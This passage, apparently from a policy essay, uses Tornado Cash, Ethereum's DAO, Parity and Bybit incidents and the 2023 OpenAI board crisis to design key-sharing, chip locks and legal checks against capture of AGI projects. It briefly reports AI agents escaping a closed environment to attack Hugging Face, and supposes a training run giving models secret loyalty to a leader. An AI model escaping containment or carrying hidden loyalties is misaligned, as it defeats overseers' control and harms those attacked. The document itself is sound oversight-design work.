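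The developers fared worse than their code. In CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020), co-founder Roman Storm argued that they could be held responsible for little now that the code ran by itself. The article also reported a warning from the Treasury's financial crimes office that services like theirs might count as money transmitters, which have legal duties.

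Dutch authorities arrested the developer Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and American prosecutors charged Storm and Roman Semenov a year later. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and Coin Center (2025) wrote an expert brief for his case. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

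These cases show that "we can't stop it any more" is a risky defence. They don't establish that courts will punish people simply for giving up control, because the Tornado Cash developers had gone on building tools around the pools, including a network of intermediaries who pay users' transaction fees.

### What an order could still achieve

Suppose an AGI project has destroyed the only key that could loosen its rules on loading a model, and a government orders the project's leaders to use the model for a forbidden purpose. They couldn't loosen the rules, but they could obey an order to train a second model without them, as Apple could set up a new fleet of HSMs. The government could also take over the staff, the training data and any computers that don't enforce the rules.

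A government could also shut down an AGI project's model, which runs in data centres with known addresses, by sending soldiers or police to cut the power. No single government can shut down Tornado Cash's contracts, because they run on computers all over the world. The model's vulnerability is mostly an advantage, because somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model. A project that wants to bind itself could therefore destroy the key that loosens the rules but keep the one that shuts the model down. Its leaders could then respond if, for example, they found a customer using the model to design a weapon. If they had destroyed both keys, they might have to answer in court for harm they could no longer prevent.

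As with Schelling's burned bridges, destroying a key discourages pressure only if the people applying the pressure believe the key is gone. A government that suspects a hidden copy may keep threatening the project's leaders even if no copy exists.

### Proving that no copy survives

Nobody can prove by inspection that a digital key has no copies, because copying it leaves the original unchanged. Making the key useless, as Tornado Cash's developers did, is safer than deleting it. A chip could contain a fuse that, once blown, makes the chip reject all further changes to its rules. Before blowing the fuses, the project could sign a harmless test update. Afterward, inspectors could try to load the update on chips they picked at random. If every chip in a large enough sample rejected it, a surviving copy of the key would be of little use. However, nobody could repair a mistake in the rules either.

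If the chips have no such fuse, the project can make sure that the complete key never exists in one place:

1. Several parties with conflicting interests, such as the nine governments, jointly generate the signing key. Each uses equipment that it brought itself.
2. They sign the final firmware together and publish it, so that outsiders can compare it with what the chips are running.
3. Each party confirms that it took part in only that one signature. This guards against a second, malicious version, which Apple's staff could only promise they hadn't signed.
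4. Each party destroys its own share.

A party that has honestly done this knows that nobody can rebuild the key, whatever the others did. An AI company couldn't offer the same assurance about a signing key it had used for years, since a copy might have survived. It would have to generate a new key with its partners and make the chips reject the old one.

The method depends on requiring every share to rebuild the key. Suppose each of nine governments independently has a 30% chance of secretly keeping its share and being willing to misuse it. If the key needs all nine shares, they have a 0.3⁹ chance of rebuilding it, or about 1 in 51,000. If any six are enough, the chance is about 2.5%. A key that will be destroyed should therefore have no spare shares, whereas the key that decrypts the model needs several. If a government loses its share before the signing, the nine can start again with a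 new key. But they have to set the threshold at nine from the beginning, because issuing new shares later wouldn't cancel the old ones.

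## Errors and approvals on Ethereum: The DAO, Parity and Bybit

A government that destroys its share of a signing key can no longer loosen a rule, but it can't repair the rule either. In 2016, a mistake in locked code on Ethereum, the public ledger that Tornado Cash runs on, allowed a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the people who ran the network changed their software to undo the theft. In 2017, a mistake in Parity's wallet code froze about 514,000 ether, which the owners still can't reach. In the 2025 Bybit theft, the code worked properly, but people with valid keys approved the theft because their screens showed a different transaction.

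Smart contracts like Tornado Cash's can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. Every computer in the network runs the same code and checks the result, so no manager can refuse a payment that the code allows, and nobody has to sue to get one. Ethereum's founders promised applications that would run "exactly as programmed", without fraud or outside interference. This appeals to anyone who wants to bind an AGI project, because such a charter would need no judge to enforce it. But the computers run the code as written, even where the programmers meant something else.

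### An investment fund without managers

The DAO was an investment fund whose members voted on how to spend its money, with a smart contract in place of managers. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Members who wanted to leave could split off into a new fund and take their share of the ether with them.

On 17 June, someone began to exploit a flaw in how the contract handled these departures. The contract paid out before updating its records, so the attacker could repeat the request and collect the same share many times. They moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a new fund of their own. In a letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. Most people called it theft, but the argument is hard to answer on the terms that Ethereum's founders had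 advertised.

The contract also delayed the attacker. On the day of the attack, Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that nobody could withdraw ether from the new fund for about 27 days. He proposed a "soft fork", a software change that would make the network reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. Researchers then found that attackers could use the change to overload the network (Hacking Distributed, *Posts from June 2016*, 2016), and the community dropped the plan. The remaining choices were to do nothing or to carry out a "hard fork", in which operators switch to software that is incompatible with the old version.

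The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind much of that software, said a poll of ether holders would set the default in its main program. Wilcke (2016), who announced this in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that "No decision is the right one". On 20 July, the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's members could reclaim their money. This included ether that friendly programmers had withdrawn to keep it from the attacker. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put support at roughly 85% of miners, the operators who assembled transactions into blocks at the time.

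### Who overrode the code

Supporters of the fork could point out that it changed only the accounts of The DAO and its offshoots, and that it was clear who owned the ether in them. Buterin told IBTimes that the decision was democratic and didn't come from the Foundation (*Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*).

A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016), they accepted that rescuing the victims had felt right at first. But they objected that people around the world disagree about right and wrong, so a ledger that a majority can edit on moral grounds is no longer reliable for anyone else. They also called the vote unrepresentative. An opinion piece in Bitcoin Magazine reported that voting had closed in less than 24 hours and that several people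 at the Foundation owned DAO tokens.

Both sides had a point. The members got their money back and the network survived, but the promise that code would run without interference now had a known exception. If most of the network agrees, it can in principle change even Ethereum code that "nobody can change", including Tornado Cash's contracts, to which nobody holds a key.

The Foundation couldn't have forced the change alone, but it had more influence than anyone else. It chose the poll and distributed the software, and operators who opposed the fork had to start the program with a special option. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) confirmed that the Foundation put its resources behind the new chain afterwards. A company that supplies the approval software for an AGI project's key holders would have similar influence through the software's default settings.

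An AGI project's code would be much easier to override than The DAO's. The Ethereum fork took five weeks of public argument and the cooperation of operators who didn't work for the Ethereum Foundation. If the project's charter is a program on its own servers, the project's head needs only a few administrators to override it. Moving the charter to Ethereum would protect its text and the record of votes, but the data centre would still run whatever its staff loaded unless the chips checked for signatures.

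A split would also be worse for an AGI project than it was for Ethereum. Everyone who held ether before the fork got coins on both ledgers, and the value of each coin depended on other people wanting it. If two factions of a project each kept a copy of the model weights, both copies would work, even if no one else recognised the faction that had abandoned the charter.

### Parity's deleted library

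Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered wallets that required several owners' signatures to make a payment. Each wallet held its own ether and list of owners, but relied on a shared program, called a library, to process instructions. In July 2017, hackers stole about $32 million from these wallets. The version that users installed after that theft contained the flaw that caused the November freeze.

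Nobody had claimed ownership of the new library itself, so anyone could claim it. The law firm Proskauer notes that a programmer had pointed this out in August and recommended a simple fix. According to the security company Sophos, Parity treated the advice as an enhancement and left it for a later update.

On 6 November, a user called devops199 made himself the library's owner and then deleted it. He apparently thought it was an ordinary wallet, and later called the whole thing an accident. The deletion froze 587 wallets containing 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million. Unlike the trustee at the cryptographers' association who lost his key, the wallets' owners still had theirs, but the program that responded to those keys had been deleted.

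### Why this mistake stayed

In April 2018, the Parity developer Afri Schoedon proposed *EIP-999*, a change to Ethereum that would put a repaired library at the old address without creating or moving any ether. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* quoted a supporter who argued that the rescue would cost little, the owners were known and the ether was definitely locked.

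An informal poll on EIP-999 drew 330 votes against, 300 in favour and nine neutral, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Evolving Debate Over EIP-999*. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* reported that critics called the poll unreliable, partly because the victims could vote with their frozen ether. Parity then promised not to split the network, and the proposal never took effect.

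Timing explains part of the difference from The DAO. In 2016, a thief was weeks away from being able to spend the ether, so delay would have let him take it. Parity's ether was frozen, so operators who were unsure could wait.

Size is a less obvious explanation for why Ethereum reversed the theft from The DAO but not the Parity freeze. The 2016 fork moved 23 times as much ether as was frozen in the Parity wallets, so a much larger share of the currency was at stake. In dollars, however, the Parity loss was about three times as large as the theft from The DAO, and the frozen ether was worth over $320 million by the time of the debate.

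By 2018, operators also knew that a fork could leave two rival currencies. Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum developer, told Bitcoin Magazine that if EIP-999 had split Ethereum, both versions would have had enough users to keep running. A commenter on Schoedon's proposal argued that once operators rescue one victim, they have to choose which others to rescue, and that people with a fortune at stake have a strong incentive to bribe them.

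Critics of EIP-999 objected that it made an exception for well-connected people. A standard procedure for rescues might have answered that objection, and an earlier draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal offered one for cases where the people directly affected agreed on the right outcome. Critics of that idea objected that rescues should remain rare exceptions. An AGI project that waits for an error before deciding who may correct it could get stuck in the same argument.

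The victims were different too. The DAO's victims included some of the people with the most influence over the software. In Parity's case, about 306,000 of the frozen ether, or 60%, belonged to Polkadot, according to The Block's *Ethereum's coming-of-age moment* (2019). Polkadot was a project of Parity's founder, and Parity was helping to build it. The rescue therefore looked like a bailout for the company that had ignored the warning, although most of the 587 wallets belonged to other people.

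Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a locked-in error is more likely to be fixed if it is urgent and harms people who can change the software. An AGI project's rule that slowly harms outsiders might meet neither condition.

The owners are still seeking a repair. *EIP-XXXX*, a proposal posted on their behalf after November 2025, would restore any library that met six technical tests, without naming Parity's. It could go ahead if the owners of at least half the affected ether consented and less than 10% was opposed. If many owners didn't respond, it would be enough for 30% of the ether to take part, with at least 83% of that in favour and less than 10% opposed. Polkadot's share alone would meet the 50% threshold. According to the proposal, a planned change to how Ethereum stores data would make the repair more complicated, and a later one might remove the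 dormant wallets altogether. An unrelated upgrade may therefore permanently prevent a repair that is technically possible today.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large store of ether in a wallet that required approval from at least three people. On 21 February 2025, its signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. The transaction they signed actually gave thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves took 401,347 ether (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (FBI, 2025) put the total loss at about $1.5 billion.

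The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website the signers used to review transactions, and changed what the website displayed. They hadn't stolen the signers' keys, and outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). Each signer's key was held on a separate device, but the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details there, an analyst told Communications of the ACM (*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*). The magazine also reported that Bybit had an AI system looking for suspicious withdrawals. It didn't stop the theft, probably because a transaction with genuine approvals looks normal.

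More signers wouldn't have helped if they had all relied on the same website. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. A script on that computer calculates the transaction's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the transaction. The signer then compares it with the fingerprint shown on the device that holds the key.

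The value of this check depends on the voting rule. Suppose a thief has altered the shared website, and each signer independently has a 50% chance of doing the second check. If a wallet has three signers and needs all of them, the theft succeeds only if all three skip the check, which has a probability of 12.5%. If the wallet needs any three of five signers, the theft succeeds if at least three skip it, which has a probability of 50%. The extra signers keep the wallet usable when one or two are absent, but they also allow the theft to succeed when one or two notice it.

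The wallet could instead suspend a transaction whenever any of the five reports a mismatch. If all five review every transaction before it goes through, the theft succeeds only when all of them skip the check, which happens about 3% of the time. However, any one of them can delay a legitimate payment by wrongly reporting a mismatch.

### Approving a training run

Council members who approve an AGI project's training runs would be in a harder position than Bybit's signers. The approval page could describe a modest run to make a model better at chemistry, while the request they sign is for a much larger run that trains the model to obey the project's head. Licensed chips would accept the signatures because they would be valid.

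The council could guard against this substitution as follows:

1. The project puts everything that defines the run into one package: the training program, the data, the starting model and the maximum amount of computing.
2. Each member's own technical adviser calculates the package's fingerprint on a computer that the project doesn't manage.
3. The members compare their results and sign that fingerprint.
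4. The chips calculate the fingerprint again and refuse to start if it doesn't match the one the members signed.

The checking software then becomes a target. If all the advisers use the same script, whoever maintains it can deceive the whole council, as the thieves deceived Bybit's signers through Safe's website. Using two scripts written by different programmers would reduce this danger.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the chips will run the package the advisers received, not how the resulting model will behave. The run that gave Dr Nathan Reeves's models their secret loyalty could have had a valid fingerprint. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data, so the advisers would need to search it, repeat the training on a smaller model and test the results, and they might still miss something.

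The council could also approve a run in stages, signing for a tenth of the computing at a time and testing the partly trained model before signing again. This would limit the harm from a mistaken approval if the dangerous behaviour appeared early enough to detect. But members who can't do the tests themselves will tend to sign whatever their advisers recommend, so whoever appoints the advisers gains much of the council's power.

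### Proving that the code is right

Formal verification can catch some mistakes before anyone locks the code. Programmers write an exact specification of what a program must do and a mathematical proof that it always does so, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Buterin was already inviting funding applications for formal verification tools on the day of the attack on The DAO. The proofs used to take experts so long that they were practical for few projects, but by 2026 AI models were writing machine-checked proofs about real software. The project doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a separate and much simpler program checks it.

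Anyone relying on a proof that a contract meets its specification has to trust the specification. For The DAO, a sensible specification would have been that no member can withdraw more than their share. The contract didn't satisfy this, so an attempt to prove it would have failed and exposed the flaw. For Parity's library, a programmer might have specified that only the owner can delete it. The code satisfied that, but anyone could become the owner, so a correct proof would not have prevented the deletion. The useful specification would have been that nobody can ever delete the library. At Bybit, proofs about the contracts would not have changed what the signers saw on their screens.

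An AGI project might similarly prove that its chips never start a training run above a certain size without three signatures. The proof wouldn't show that the limit is too high, or that someone can get the same result with ten smaller runs. A specification can also match exactly what the founders wanted and still be unwise. If the head's staff write the specification, they decide which loopholes the proof doesn't cover, so the council needs its own people to read it, even if an AI writes everything else.

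### Keys for repairs and emergencies

Many smart contracts let someone replace their code later. *EIP-6913* (Morriss, 2023) gives two reasons for this, to make improvements and to put off decisions. If Parity's wallets had let their owners switch to another library, the owners could have recovered their ether within days. But Bybit's wallet did allow this kind of change, which let the disguised transaction replace the code that controlled the wallet with code that gave the thieves control.

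A waiting period makes an upgrade key less dangerous. If every change to the code had taken effect only after two weeks, Bybit would probably have noticed the replacement and cancelled it. An AGI project could impose the same delay on changes to its locked rules, but a known flaw would also remain in place for two weeks. The holders of the upgrade key could still rewrite the charter if nobody objected in time, so the project should choose them as carefully as the people who can unlock its model.

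An emergency stop can cover those two weeks, because whoever holds it can halt the system while others prepare a repair. The DAO's 27-day delay provided this time by luck, and the soft fork's failure shows the risk of designing a stop during the emergency. The stop should also be reversible. According to Finance Magnates' *Parity*, Parity conceded that the freeze would not have happened if its library had lacked a delete function. If the person who deleted the library had only been able to pause it, and the owners had been able to restart it, the problem would have been far smaller.

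Even when a stop is reversible, whoever can order it can use it to demand concessions, much as a council member can by refusing to sign a chip licence. An AGI project could let one council member order a pause that expires after three days unless a majority extends it. That member shouldn't be able to renew the pause alone, because repeated renewals could make it last a year.

Buterin's advice after the attack on The DAO included the cruder precaution of not putting more than about $10 million into one contract until programmers had more experience. Such a cap limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw without giving anyone a new key. An AGI project could similarly lock an older model first and invite outsiders to attack the lock for a year before relying on it for the newest model. During that year, though, only the project's ordinary rules would restrain its leaders from misusing the newest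 model.

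## Rules enforced by law: the OpenAI board in 2023

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had full legal power to do so and used no technical means to enforce the decision. Four days later, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were set to leave the board. It is the best-known case of a legal check on the head of an AI company, and later lawsuits have made much of the record public.

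OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019, it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors, with a cap on their returns, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that its independent directors held no shares in the business. In principle, this structure was a stronger check than most companies have.

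The board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it hard for them to do their job.

More detail came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, another co-founder, took OpenAI to trial for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified about a pattern of behaviour by Altman that included resisting the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was honest. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and reported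 that Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the board about the release. Musk's side selected these documents to support its case, so they give an incomplete account.

### Five days in November

The directors told Altman at noon on Friday 17 November that he was being removed as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had heard only 10 to 15 minutes earlier from Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive. By that night, Brockman and the head of research had resigned.

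On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire the whole team and match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday, Emmett Shear replaced Murati. That night, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at the company (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

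By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). According to the letter, Microsoft had promised all of them jobs (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). The letter also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true for a charity whose purpose is not to preserve a company. But Sutskever signed the letter too. He later testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

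On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft by text message. Nadella later testified, according to GeekWire, that he had opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, and that the board could have ignored his objections. Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

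OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman, then voted to reinstate him after five days of opposition from the staff and the main investor. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Whether this counts as leadership capture depends on who was right about Altman, since someone who thinks the directors acted rashly will see the staff as correcting a mistake. On either view, the legal power to remove him wasn't enough to keep him out.

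### Two attorneys general

The law was more effective when OpenAI wanted to change its structure. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered in the state, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent a year and a half on his own investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

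OpenAI dropped the first plan under this pressure and completed a different one on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it. An agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, including a change in who controls the company.

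The attorneys general had an advantage that the 2023 board lacked, because OpenAI couldn't get what it needed from them anywhere else. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of the year, and an objection from either state could have delayed that. OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft, but moving wouldn't have let OpenAI replace the attorney general of Delaware. ICANN's dependence on resolver operators restrains it in much the same way.

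But the Delaware review took more than a year. That was tolerable because the restructuring could wait. A review that slow could come too late to stop a project head with a finished model, since he could use it to plan his election in an afternoon.

The restructuring also loosened some older commitments. It removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, although that may have mattered little. In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief had written that the cap exceeded the value of 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining". A more important rule had let OpenAI's board cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had reached AGI. Now an independent panel has to make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 whatever the panel decides, as GeekWire reported. OpenAI and Microsoft could change these terms because both agreed. The public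 also had an interest in the old terms but could block the changes only through the attorneys general.

The Foundation's control also has weak points. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control even after selling its 26% stake in the business, because that control comes from a special class of shares. But the Foundation's board may choose to give up those shares. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, counts 11 directors on that board, nine of whom also sit on the board of the business they are meant to oversee. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second Foundation director who is not on the business's board, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding a second.

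Legal checks also tend to come after the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

Courts can reject a claim without ruling on its merits. After three weeks of testimony in Musk's case, the jury took two hours to decide that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

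### If the board had held the keys

If OpenAI had encrypted its models in 2023, given each of its six directors a share of the key, and required four shares to decrypt them, the four directors who dismissed Altman could have decrypted the models, while he and Brockman could not. After Sutskever changed sides on Monday, each camp would have had three shares, so neither could have decrypted them. If only three shares had been required, both camps could have.

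On Friday, the four directors could have avoided the deadlock by issuing themselves a new set of shares, any three of which would open the models. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would then have kept control without Sutskever. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's original shares would still have been one short of the old threshold.

The lock would have stopped Altman from taking a readable copy out of storage. The directors could also have stopped OpenAI's services with a way to clear the models already running. Keys give the most power to directors who are willing to let the company fail, but these directors had no objection to the models and wanted the company to continue under someone else. Locking out its customers would have brought on the collapse that Sutskever feared.

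Microsoft would have limited even those directors' power. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella said that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need". Windows Report's *Microsoft confident of its AI setup, CEO says, not reliant on OpenAI* quotes him as saying on a podcast, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." If Microsoft already had readable copies of OpenAI's models, the directors' keys would have protected only later models. If it didn't, it could have sued the board for withholding what it had licensed. Microsoft also owned the supercomputers, had obtained OpenAI's know-how, and had won the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra reported. With most of OpenAI's staff, it would have been unusually well placed to train a replacement.

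The economist Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on contracts, argues that contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every case or describe it precisely enough for a court. When a contract doesn't settle a question about an asset, the owner decides. Owning an asset also gives power over people who need it for their work. OpenAI's board controlled the company's assets, but the company's staff could do much the same work at Microsoft, so that control gave the directors little power over them.

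Locked weights would have changed that only to the extent that Microsoft couldn't replace the weights. If retraining had taken six months (an invented figure), the staff would have lost more by leaving, and the directors would have had more bargaining power. The directors might have used the time to explain themselves or to find a successor whom the staff would accept. Altman would probably still have come back, perhaps under a board that he and Microsoft had less say in choosing. But this is a guess about how several hundred people would have behaved, and no one can settle it from the court records.

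### Code against law

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* that software regulates people much as law does, by making some actions possible and others impossible. A password requirement, for example, can keep uninvited visitors out of a website without a statute. Lessig meant this partly as a warning, because programmers can make such rules without answering to the public as legislators do. In an AGI project, whoever writes the lock's code likewise sets rules for everyone else there.

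Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, wanted to build contracts into software and hardware so that breaking them would be expensive, or even prohibitively so. His example was the vending machine, which enforces a sale without a judge because it won't release the goods until someone pays.

The main advantage of code against leadership capture is that it can act before a rule is broken. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT when it was already public. A lock that required their signatures for the launch would have forced Altman to ask them first, which would have kept them informed even if they always agreed. The wording of the rule would still have mattered, because a lock that required signatures only for new models would have allowed the launch of ChatGPT, which Altman described as a research preview of existing technology.

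Enforcing a rule with code also means the board doesn't have to sue, which matters because a lawsuit might end like Musk's, without an answer. Code also leaves a leader less room to reinterpret the rule. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a "release", but a determined chief executive might argue that giving a model to 10,000 selected customers is only a test. A chip that requires a signature before it loads the model won't load it without one, whatever the executive calls the deployment.

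Legal rules can express duties that no program could check. The board's finding that Sam Altman was "not consistently candid" was a judgement formed over many conversations. The duty to benefit all of humanity is even vaguer, but the attorneys general used it to negotiate specific terms. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AGI project relies on judgement throughout. Developers would have to make a positive case that the work is safe before each new stage. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them rather than just record them. She also wants the project to be able to abandon a rapid push for AGI, which a rigid technical lock might obstruct if its designers hadn't planned for it.

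In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Levy criticized smart contracts more broadly, arguing that people often leave terms vague on purpose, or choose not to enforce them, because they expect to keep working together. An AGI project's partners might likewise rather overlook a late report than have their chips stop working because of it.

Hart's point about incomplete contracts also applies to code. A judge can resolve a gap in a contract by asking what the parties meant, but a gap in a program requires somebody to override it, as Ethereum's operators did after the theft from The DAO. Discretion therefore remains when rules are written in code, and it belongs to whoever can change the program.

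The law also applies outside the project, so a court can freeze a leader's bank account, forbid a cloud company to sell him computing power, or send him to prison. But a court order works only if officials carry it out, and a leader with a powerful enough AI might be able to intimidate them or have allies who could protect him.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a board or a court should decide whether a leader has become untrustworthy, because that takes human judgement. Code is better suited to blocking a short list of acts that would make his dismissal pointless, such as copying the weights, removing the other key holders or starting a training run in secret. It can block these acts without assessing the leader, and only has to do so until the board or court has dealt with him.

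### Combining them

Lessig pointed out that governments can regulate behaviour indirectly by requiring changes to code. A statute could combine legal and technical enforcement by requiring an AGI project to maintain its lock, let outsiders test it, and report any change to the list of key holders. It could also make bypassing the lock a crime for both the engineer who does it and the executive who orders it, which would give the engineer a strong reason to refuse.

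The agreement between OpenAI and California would be a good place to add a legal requirement for a technical lock. Under the agreement, a notice that lacks the required information doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21-day notice period. The attorney general can hire experts to review major transactions at the Foundation's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the agreement doesn't cover cryptographic keys or chips, so the safety committee's power to halt a release still depends on employees obeying the committee. California could ask for a term requiring that OpenAI's servers not load a new model for customers without the committee's cryptographic signature. The term should allow for repairs, or the company might have to choose between breaking the law and running a lock it knows is faulty.

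A lock can also give the courts time to act. If any change to the key holders takes effect only after 21 days, and the attorney general is told on the first day, a judge would have three weeks to block it. The OpenAI crisis lasted less than a quarter of that time.

Even an unreliable lock could help a good deal, because it only has to delay a leader long enough for a court to stop him. Suppose, using invented figures, that a court would stop him 30% of the time if he could act at once, and 70% of the time if it had three weeks. If the lock holds for those three weeks in 60% of cases, the chance of stopping him rises from 30% to 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

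The delay should apply to the leader's powers, not to the board's power to suspend him. If OpenAI's directors had needed to give Altman three weeks' notice, he could have used that time to organise the staff letter before he lost his job.

The project also has to decide in advance what happens if the judge hasn't ruled within the 21 days. If the change takes effect by default, the leader's lawyers can get it through just by prolonging the case. If it stays blocked, anyone with grounds to sue can delay a legitimate change, such as replacing a key holder who has died. The project could allow undisputed replacements and keep disputed ones on hold while its existing services continue.

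Courts could also correct a lock's mistakes by ordering the key holders to sign, which restores much of the flexibility lost with a purely technical device. But whoever controls the courts can then open the lock, and the British order to Apple showed that a government may not need an open hearing to make its demands. An American project could reduce this danger by requiring signatures from three of five key holders and placing three of the five abroad. An American judge could then compel only two. But if the locked rule turned out to be harmful, the judge couldn't get it changed without help from another country.
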